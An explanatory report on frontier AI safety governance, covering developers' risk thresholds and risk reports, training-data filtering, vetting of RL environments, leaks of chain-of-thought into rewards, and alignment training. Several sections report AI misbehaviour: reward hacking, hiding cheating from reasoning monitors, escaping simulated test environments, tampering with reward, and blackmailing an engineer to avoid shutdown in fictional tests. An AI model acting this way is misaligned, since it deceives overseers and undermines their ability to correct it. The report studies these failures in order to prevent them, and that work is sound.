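| Anthropic | It assesses the overall risk in a report every three to six months. | It must delay in two situations that depend on its competitors, and may choose to delay in others. |
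| OpenAI | It has treated a model as over the threshold when it could not rule this out. | It does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk enough. |
| Google DeepMind | It sets an alert level designed to go off before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and then analyses how close the model is. | It withholds general release until a company body approves a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. |

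The frameworks also cover different dangers. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's four thresholds cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A developer following Anthropic's list would have had no cyber threshold to apply to Astra.

All three companies make the final decision themselves. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. This is useful when the evidence is weak, because staff can later check whether any of those changes has occurred.

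### From thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because the original approach had not worked as hoped. The company had expected that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead, its models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, but it had a weak case for asking others to do the same when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

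Anthropic also thought it might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels by itself. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

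In version 3, Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the danger is contained, and no longer lists the exact controls in advance. Its own duty to delay applies in two situations, both involving a model capable enough to cross the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and it must match them. Neither duty applies if a competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards, the case that worries Anthropic most.

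This version relies more on risk reports, in which Anthropic must describe the dangers it has considered, the evidence about its models and the safeguards in place, and judge how much risk remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. If its case depends heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

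In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, Anthropic assessed misalignment by considering known problems, hidden problems that would appear in many settings, and hidden problems that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each, it estimated how likely the problem was, how much harm it would cause and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. The individual estimates pointed to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain.

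The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) examined the argument in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are bad at acting covertly, and Anthropic acknowledged that several other claims would fail if this one did. The evidence for this claim comes from evaluations, but a model that was good at acting covertly might hide that ability during them.

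The report nevertheless revealed much more than a statement that no model had crossed a threshold would have. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers' coverage, which led it to revise its earlier estimate of chemical and biological risk (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources in one case, and that it had an internal system, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests had become saturated. thezvi had doubted the value of risk reports but changed his mind after reading this one.

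The main loss is a promise that outsiders can hold the company to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first policy, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy requires no particular safeguard when a risk rating rises from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can still delay when no rule requires it, and in November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to strengthen a new model's safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

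Reports also go out of date quickly. The August report covered models as of July 15. The Trust could have requested an outside review but had not done so when the report appeared. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, nearly four months after the coverage date. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

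Version 3 keeps that threshold, but Anthropic has found it hard to define. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of improvement at the earlier pace. If normal progress multiplied a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI assistance would not count if it only kept overall progress from slowing down.

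A company can also meet this threshold based on what it expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus on November 10 that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two judgements are compatible, but the later one is a forecast, which no test of an existing model could have settled.

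### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why a developer might pay for safeguards without proof of danger. Suppose that a model may have a dangerous ability. If it does, releasing it with ordinary protections would cause an expected loss of $10 billion. Stronger safeguards would cost $20 million and halve the loss. If *p* is the probability that the model has the ability, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of

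*p* × 0.5 × $10 billion = *p* × $5 billion.

They pay off when this is more than $20 million, so the break-even probability is

*p* = $20 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.004, or 0.4%.

If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has the ability, spending $20 million on safeguards prevents an expected $250 million in losses. The spending breaks even at a probability of 0.4%, so a developer who waits until the ability is more likely present than absent is using a threshold 125 times too high.

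A negative test result may not change the decision. Suppose the developer starts at 5% and runs a test that would detect the ability 80% of the time if the model had it, with no false alarms. After a negative result, the probability is

(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

This is still above 0.4%. For a negative result to justify leaving out the safeguards, the test would have to detect the ability about 92% of the time, and few evaluators could show that it does.

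The starting probability is the least reliable number in the calculation. It is an expert's judgment about one model, because there is no record of similar models from which to calculate it. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 5%, the same formula can support opposite decisions. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend numerical estimates where the evidence allows, as in nuclear safety and aviation, and working through specific scenarios where the margin of error would be too large.

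The $20 million may also leave out important costs, since OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including cyber defence. If the full cost were $500 million, the break-even probability would rise to 10%. Safeguards are also worth less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, which is Anthropic's worry about acting alone. If a rival offered a similar model without protections and the safeguards therefore prevented only 5% of the loss, the break-even probability would be 4%, even at the original cost of $20 million.

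The calculation also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. The developer pays for the safeguards, while most of the losses would fall on the victims of an attack, many of whom may never have used the model. Suppose the developer would bear only 1% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business. Its own expected loss would be $100 million, and the safeguards would reduce that by $50 million, so they would make financial sense for the developer only if *p* were above 40%. Between 0.4% and 40%, safeguards that benefit society would lose the company money. Caputo and colleagues point out that deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political question that society has so far left largely to the companies.

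### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments face the same choice when they consider rules for the whole industry. The *International AI Safety Report* calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. AI makes this dilemma harder because a model's abilities can change faster than researchers can study their effects.

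*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, 2025) argues that policymakers should base rules on scientific understanding and careful analysis, and should also use policy to produce better evidence. Governments could start immediately, for example by encouraging testing before release, requiring developers to publish more about their safety practices, monitoring harms after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

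Stephen Casper and co-authors warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can become a reason for delay. They pointed to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research while evidence of harm accumulated. They also argued that the available evidence is biased, because AI companies control much of the information and researchers study some harms more than others. Regulators who act only on well-documented harms will neglect harms that are new or hard to measure.

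METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some support to the point about control of information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, but regulators and the public still lack the evidence they would need under a strict standard of proof.

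The two groups agree on a good deal. Casper and co-authors also want governments to begin with rules that make risks easier to study, such as requirements to document models and report incidents. Such rules are much less burdensome than banning a model, so they need less evidence to justify them. It is harder to resolve the disagreement over more burdensome measures, such as holding back a model, when the danger is plausible and the evidence will take a year to collect. Even if governments ask for better evidence, they must still decide what to do during that year.

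Precaution can also become routine. If developers cannot rule out a danger for one model, they usually cannot rule it out for the next, more capable one. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, and by August 2026 it had given several models the same rating. When every new model gets the same rating, outsiders can no longer tell from it whether anything has changed. Staff may also come to see the safeguards as paperwork, and users will press the company to loosen safeguards that interrupt their legitimate work.

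A safeguard can still work after it becomes routine. A classifier that blocks weapons advice gives the same protection whether or not the company considers the model unusual, as long as someone checks that it is working. Precautionary ratings are more informative if the developer says what evidence would confirm or remove them and then looks for it. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra had reached the Critical level to confirming it. For biological weapons, Anthropic still could not say nine months after releasing Opus 4 whether its models had definitely crossed the threshold.

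## Controlling what a model learns in training

Developers can influence whether a model acquires an ability even when they cannot measure that ability reliably. A model that has read no malware during training is less likely to write effective malware, and a model that has never earned reward by cheating has had less chance to develop a habit of it. These benefits do not depend on developers detecting the ability or habit later, so controls on learning matter more as tests become weaker.

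These controls can also fail, because someone has to recognise a dangerous document or a flawed task. But a developer can read the document or try the task, which is usually easier than finding out everything a finished model can do.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the data

Developers can filter pretraining data by keyword or with classifiers trained to recognise dangerous material, such as detailed descriptions of attacks. In 2025 Anthropic experimented with removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its pretraining data.

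The Frontier Model Forum warns that much dangerous knowledge is also useful. Text about pathogens helps a model assist with vaccine research, and a model trained without it would be much worse at medicine. A model may also infer dangerous information from harmless sources, for example by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques. Users can reintroduce information filtered out of the training data by pasting it into a prompt or fine-tuning the model on it.

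In 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model that is open-weight (its developer publishes the weights). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive abilities as fears grew that AI could greatly increase hacking. Moonshot removed data related to cybersecurity from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, while trying to preserve general programming skill.

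Moonshot's internal test requires a model to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on it, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). A version without filtering scored 90.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) covers the same release.

Filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the unfiltered version had gained over the predecessor. The effect looks larger if we count failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The filtered model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

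Moonshot's stated goal was only to avoid publishing open weights that would extend the limit of cyber capabilities. Partial removal can achieve this if other available models are already as capable, but it does not make the new model safe. Filtering is especially important for open-weight models because the developer cannot monitor people who run the model on their own computers. It also cannot stop them from fine-tuning the model on hacking material.

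The developer of Beam also left collections of exploits, malware source code and practical attack techniques out of the training data, and trained the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's ability to carry out attacks on its own as "competent but clearly bounded", based on 50 capture-the-flag challenges. A score for the finished model cannot show how much of the limitation comes from filtering. Moonshot's comparison with an unfiltered version is more informative, but it requires extra training.

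### Confining dangerous knowledge to part of the model

Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. AI researchers are therefore looking for ways to keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model. Training normally spreads what a model learns about a subject across many of its weights, mixed with everything else. If researchers can direct what the model learns from dangerous documents into a chosen group of weights, they can later remove that group and leave the rest of the model largely intact.

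In December 2025, Anthropic published work on removing knowledge this way. In July 2026, it published a related method that isolates dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, in modules that a developer can switch on or off. A company could turn on a virology module for a vetted laboratory, leave it off for everyone else, and delete it before an open-weight release.

The developer has to decide which dangerous knowledge to isolate in a separate module before training the model. If the sorting misses a dangerous document, the rest of the model can learn from it. A company that runs the model also has to protect its weights, because a thief who stole the whole model could switch the module on.

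Developers who did not plan ahead can try unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model after training. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that people may be able to reverse unlearning by fine-tuning the model on a small dataset, and that the model may infer the missing knowledge from related information. Developers could also build specialised models, such as one that is good at medical diagnosis but knows little about weapons, though they would need to maintain several. The Forum regards these methods as exploratory, and developers currently rely more on safeguards that apply after release.

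### Vetting RL environments

Filtering documents does not stop a model from learning to cheat by trial and error during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has found that defective training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, especially those in which the model can cheat or can succeed only by cheating.

Starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic built tools to find such problems. It had not detected that model's tendency to reward hack until late in training. Anthropic began with a few classifiers and eventually had an automated system that reviewed every environment before and during training runs.

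The three-day rollback of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 began when staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some tasks had mentioned a reviewer, but the model now wrote these notes in tasks that did not. It was also piling on disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, changed the environments to keep it from relearning the behaviour, and resumed training.

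Anthropic lost little work in the rollback because it noticed the problem early. A developer that notices only near the end of a run has to discard far more work or try to train the habit out, and it may not be able to tell whether the habit is gone or just harder to detect.

Anthropic restarted a later training run because of a faulty dataset. According to the company's August 2026 Risk Report, which thezvi quotes, the dataset contained examples of misbehaviour and was meant to teach the model to report it. A bug made training reward the misbehaviour as well as the report. At that stage, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point to continue harmful behaviour that someone had written into its side of the conversation.

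Tests showed that fixing the bug had mostly corrected the behaviour, but they could not rule out other remaining effects. Anthropic restarted training from a point before the faulty dataset to produce the final version of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describing the restart as "an abundance of caution". thezvi approved of the decision but thought a restart should have been the obvious response.

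By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than its staff could check them, because a person had to review and decide on each one that the vetting system flagged. According to Anthropic, the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month in April. During the freeze, it rebuilt the software that ran the environments and wrote specifications that every environment and reward had to meet. The people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training.

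During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, so not every flagged environment had taught the model to cheat. These environments were already in use, which suggests that earlier checks had missed many faults.

Anthropic later found that people reviewing the new system's flags had sometimes dismissed correct ones as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and that the automated system flags 90 of them along with 60 sound ones, so 40% of the 150 flags are false alarms. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 20 of the 90 correct flags, 30 flawed environments stay in use instead of the 10 that the system missed.

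In this example, a developer would gain more by reducing false alarms or requiring a second opinion before dismissing a flag than by making the automated system more sensitive. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags and working with the people who build the environments to make its checks more precise.

After the summer incidents, the company also suspended higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It added a classifier to monitor for attempts to escape the training environment, and designed the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection. A general difficulty with monitoring during training is that a model that earns less reward whenever a monitor flags its behavior may learn to avoid detection.

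### Keeping written reasoning out of the reward

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they act or answer. Developers use automated monitors to search the CoT for signs that a model plans to cheat or has noticed that it is being tested.

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it will alter a program's tests to make its own code pass, and then does so. If the scoring system reads the reasoning and gives a low reward, the model may learn not to cheat. But it may instead learn to cheat without mentioning it, which would still earn the reward. The developer would then see no mention of cheating in the reasoning and might wrongly conclude that it had stopped. To prevent this, developers try to base rewards only on the model's actions and answers.

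Anthropic has repeatedly failed to keep the two separate. It found that incorrect settings had exposed models' reasoning while the system calculated rewards, and that this had influenced training. The August 2026 Risk Report, again quoted by thezvi, estimates the share of training episodes affected:

| Model | Episodes in which reasoning leaked into training |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
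| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

thezvi treats these figures as lower bounds. Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost all the leaks, only to find more. An earlier company report had given a figure of about 8% for Mythos Preview, according to the forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. That figure referred to reasoning exposed to the reward system, while the 5.1% refers to leaked episodes that Anthropic used in training, so the two may not be directly comparable.

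The percentages alone don't show how much damage the leaks did, because the damage probably also depends on the tasks and on when in training the leaks happened. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* points out that one of the leaks affecting Opus 4.6 was small but concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic believes the leaks made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become a less faithful account of what the model was doing.

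The forum post warns that developers may now miss deliberate misbehaviour or mistake it for an accident. If they use an affected model's reasoning to begin training its successor, the successor may also learn to obscure its reasoning. The post adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on being able to monitor reasoning, and that the leaks may not reflect how carefully the company usually does its safety work.

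Monitoring can also fail when a model's own reasoning is biased. Anthropic tested new reasoning monitors on the summer incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 for this reason.

A developer can look for leaks without waiting for the model's behaviour to change. For example, engineers could place a distinctive phrase in the reasoning and check whether it reaches the scoring system. They would need to repeat the check whenever they changed the training software, since Anthropic traced its leaks to several faults.

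### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

To find out what could happen without environment vetting, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own flawed RL environments. Models had cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had judged that models could cheat in the others.

Anthropic then tested the model in scenarios that drew partly on the incidents at AISI and OpenAI. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the tested model could not affect any real system. The model had become strongly motivated to get high scores and was willing to cause harm to get them. It broke out of simulated test environments and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and give dangerous weapons advice to satisfy a grader.

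Anthropic ran the same cyber scenarios on an earlier version of the model, from before the extra training, and on several of its publicly available models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that the extra training caused the change. The comparison with the public models suggests that ordinary training, with its imperfect vetting, does not have such severe effects.

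But the experiment does not show what caused the summer incidents. Anthropic chose environments with known faults, while its production models train on a much larger, reviewed mix. A large amount of reward hacking in training can evidently make a model dangerous, but this does not establish how much a small amount contributed to any particular incident.

Anthropic later investigated the biased reasoning it had found in the incidents but could not identify a single cause. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training environments were not directly rewarding such reasoning. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to escape test environments more often than others, but has not confirmed this. It also believes that the set-up of the evaluations contributed.

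Other experiments have had mixed results. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat in the company's RL environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI looked for the same effect outside a company's production training and, as the title indicates, found it only in part. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes training two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many coding environments that allowed cheating. Neither model became severely misaligned. The effect probably depends on the model, the environments and the rest of its training, so a developer cannot assume that another company's result applies to its own models.

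It is also hard to tell why a model behaves well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier research. A system that earns reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level may simply learn to run to the right, and the mistake shows only when someone moves the coin. Similarly, a model may do a task properly because it cares about the result or because doing so has always earned reward. The paper tries to measure reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs.

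### Alignment training

Developers also train models directly towards good behaviour. The 2025 Anthropic study found that safety training on ordinary conversations made a model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. So did "inoculation prompting", in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. This almost eliminated the more blatant misalignment, plausibly because a model with permission to cheat does not learn to think of itself as breaking the rules.

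*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what works. The Claude 4 models had sometimes taken harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in situations that resembled the test reduced its average rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the model's choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this training reduced it to about 1%.

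The researchers achieved a similar improvement with a dataset that did not resemble the test and was one twenty-eighth the size of the largest one that did. In its examples, a user described an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. This smaller dataset also produced better behaviour on a broader assessment. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

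Training a model on examples close to a test can make the test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on some examples like these, almost never resorted to blackmail in a test for it. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who relied on the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. Developers should therefore keep some alignment tests, and close imitations of them, out of training.

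More recent evidence relates more closely to the summer incidents. When Anthropic added more alignment environments to reinforcement learning, models showed less biased reasoning on a test the company had kept out of training. This may explain some of the improvement in its newest models. Follow-up work to the 80-environment experiment also found that alignment environments can substantially reduce reward hacking.

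AI systems can now design some of this training. Anthropic asked Claude to correct ten alignment failures in other models, including reward hacking. Its methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the models' scores and a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during development and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Anthropic did not test whether these gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. The alignment gains that Kutasov and colleagues measured did survive it, but those gains came from different methods. Automated research also reintroduces the problem it is meant to solve, because the AI researcher can cheat. A monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the project (2.4%).

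Developers have to check the data used in alignment training as carefully as any other data. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it helps prevent | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous data | Detailed knowledge of weapons or attacks | Worse performance in legitimate science and security work | The model scores well on private tests of the removed subject, or regains the ability after brief fine-tuning |
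| Confining knowledge to modules | Access to dual-use knowledge by people who have no permission to use it | Planning and sorting data before training | The model can still answer dangerous questions with the module off |
| Vetting RL environments | Learning to cheat or cause harm in order to succeed | Staff time and slower production of environments | Unreviewed flags build up, or environments that reviewers cleared turn out to be faulty |
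| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | Keeping a bad habit that the model has just learned | Lost training time and computing | The habit returns when training resumes |
| Keeping reasoning out of rewards | Learning to hide plans from monitors | Regular checks of the training software | An audit finds another leak, or misbehaviour occurs with no sign of it in the reasoning |
| Alignment training | Harmful choices in situations that other controls did not anticipate | Producing varied, high-quality examples | Scores improve on tests similar to the training but not on other tests |

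## Controlling what a system learns after it has been assessed

An assessment covers one version of a model, running with specific tools and a set amount of computing power. Developers and users can change all of these later, so a system may gain a dangerous ability after passing its tests. A developer can forbid such changes, approve some of them in advance, or test the system again when something important changes.

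### How a system gains ability after testing

The most direct way is further training, which calls for the same vetting of RL environments as the original training. AISI saw how much it can matter when it received a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier checkpoint had failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The newer one succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

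Models can also change after their public release. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it was continually revising its models, and that its scores for older models came from recent versions and might differ slightly from those it had published earlier. A model's name therefore doesn't always identify the version evaluators tested. Customers can also fine-tune a model on their own examples, which may give it specialist skills or weaken its refusals.

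Other gains need no change to the underlying model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call them "non-model gains" and describe three main types:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing on each answer.
- **Systems gain** comes from better tools, prompts or supporting software, or from fine-tuning for a narrow use.
- **Asset gain** comes from access to something the developer and its testers did not have, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

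Inference gain can let a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). In AISI's simulated network attacks, performance would probably have kept improving beyond the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI now publishes a curve showing how GPT-5.6's performance changes with the amount of reasoning. This is more useful than a single score because readers can see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

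Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools for reading and debugging code, is an example of systems gain. It was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Building such a system costs far less than training a frontier model, and once the design is public, anyone can copy it. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for cyber espionage.

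Asset gain is the hardest to estimate because developers cannot test a model with secrets they do not hold. For example, an intelligence agency might connect a model to its own collection of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised datasets improved performance by the same amount as increasing pretraining compute a thousandfold would have. However, only the few organisations that hold such assets can benefit from them.

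### Memory and continual learning

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information from one conversation to another. The software saves notes or searches old conversations, then adds the relevant text to the model's prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it may still make the system more capable. For example, an agent that records which approaches failed can resume a long task without repeating them. An attacker may also be able to plant an instruction in one session that affects later sessions. Evaluators who start every test with an empty memory will miss both effects.

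In continual learning, a model's weights change during use. Most current language models do not work this way, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. Goemans and colleagues warn that a safe model could become unsafe if malicious users fed it harmful examples, or if it lost some of its safety training by accident. If each customer's copy learned separately, testing one copy would provide little evidence about the others.

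The leading developers' rules on reassessment are too general to settle when a system with memory needs another test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a new assessment if "significant new features" make the old one no longer reasonably applicable. Memory is not among the examples, and an internal safety group decides doubtful cases. Anthropic publishes a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A memory that fills up over several months might never produce a single change large enough to meet either condition.

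### Freezing a version or approving changes in advance

The strictest option is to freeze the assessed version. The developer does not change the weights, tools, computing limits or memory settings that evaluators tested, and any change requires a new assessment. This makes it clear what the results cover. But freezing delays repairs, including improvements to safeguards, and the developer cannot freeze the software that customers build around the model.

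Another choice is to approve a range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

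Suppose a company sells software that detects tumours in scans and wants to retrain it on images from more types of scanner. Its plan would specify the new data, the tests and the minimum accuracy. A retrained version that passed those tests could go to hospitals without further review. Extending the software to a different disease would normally fall outside the plan and need a new application.

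A frontier developer could similarly approve small fine-tuning runs on customer-service data, as long as the model stayed below set limits on tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI already has a looser rule of this kind. If a model is below the High threshold, a version that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning it, compressing it or training a smaller model to imitate it ordinarily needs no additional safeguards, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the new version is significantly more capable.

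The comparison with medical devices has limits. A tumour detector has a defined purpose, and its manufacturer can check its answers against confirmed diagnoses. A frontier model has many uses, and training meant to improve its programming may also make it better at hacking. If the model already scores near the maximum on the hacking tests, they cannot measure further improvement, so the developer has no reliable limit to write into the plan. The FDA also reviews a manufacturer's plan, while frontier developers mostly approve their own changes.

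Advance approval therefore suits small, well-understood changes better than major training runs. For major runs, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed a stricter requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

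### Reassessing when a trigger is met

Most existing rules take a third approach, in which the developer can keep changing a system but must reassess it after certain events or a fixed period. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might do this under the EU Code of Practice, a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI.

| Framework | What triggers a check | What the developer does |
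|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Enabling fine-tuning, publishing weights, adding significant features, or an unexpectedly large gain from a minor update | Tests the system's abilities again if the existing reports no longer apply |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, for models under the EU AI Act | Further training that materially changes abilities, new uses or integrations that materially raise risk, or a serious incident | Assesses the risk and updates its report if the case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined |
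| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of one that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Publishes an analysis, within 30 days of identifying such an internal model |
| METR, example based on the EU Code | Each doubling of effective compute, each phase of post-training, new tools, access for new teams, important internal uses, or new abilities on benchmarks | Runs lighter tests, followed by a full reassessment if there is a material change |

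Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. METR's example is the most useful of the four for catching gradual change, because its lighter tests take place before anyone has concluded that the risk has risen. The OpenAI rules in the first row may be out of date, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

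The European Commission's guidelines treat later training by the original developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the duty to assess risk continues after release. Under the Code, developers also review their most capable models every six months, with three exceptions. OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

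The first exception works only if the developer can detect a change, and saturated tests may not show one. The second saves work on a model that is about to be surpassed as the most capable, but people may keep using that model for months.

People outside the company can also find new ways to increase a model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and research papers for these methods, and reassess their models when they find one. They also suggest that evaluators ask what an attacker with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. This is easier to answer than what the model could do with unlimited effort, although developers may still miss some uses.

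Goemans and colleagues want other organisations to take on some of the work. A company that makes a model much more capable by building an agent around it could run its own safety tests. Cloud providers could look for unusual computing patterns, though privacy rules may prevent this and misuse may look like ordinary use.

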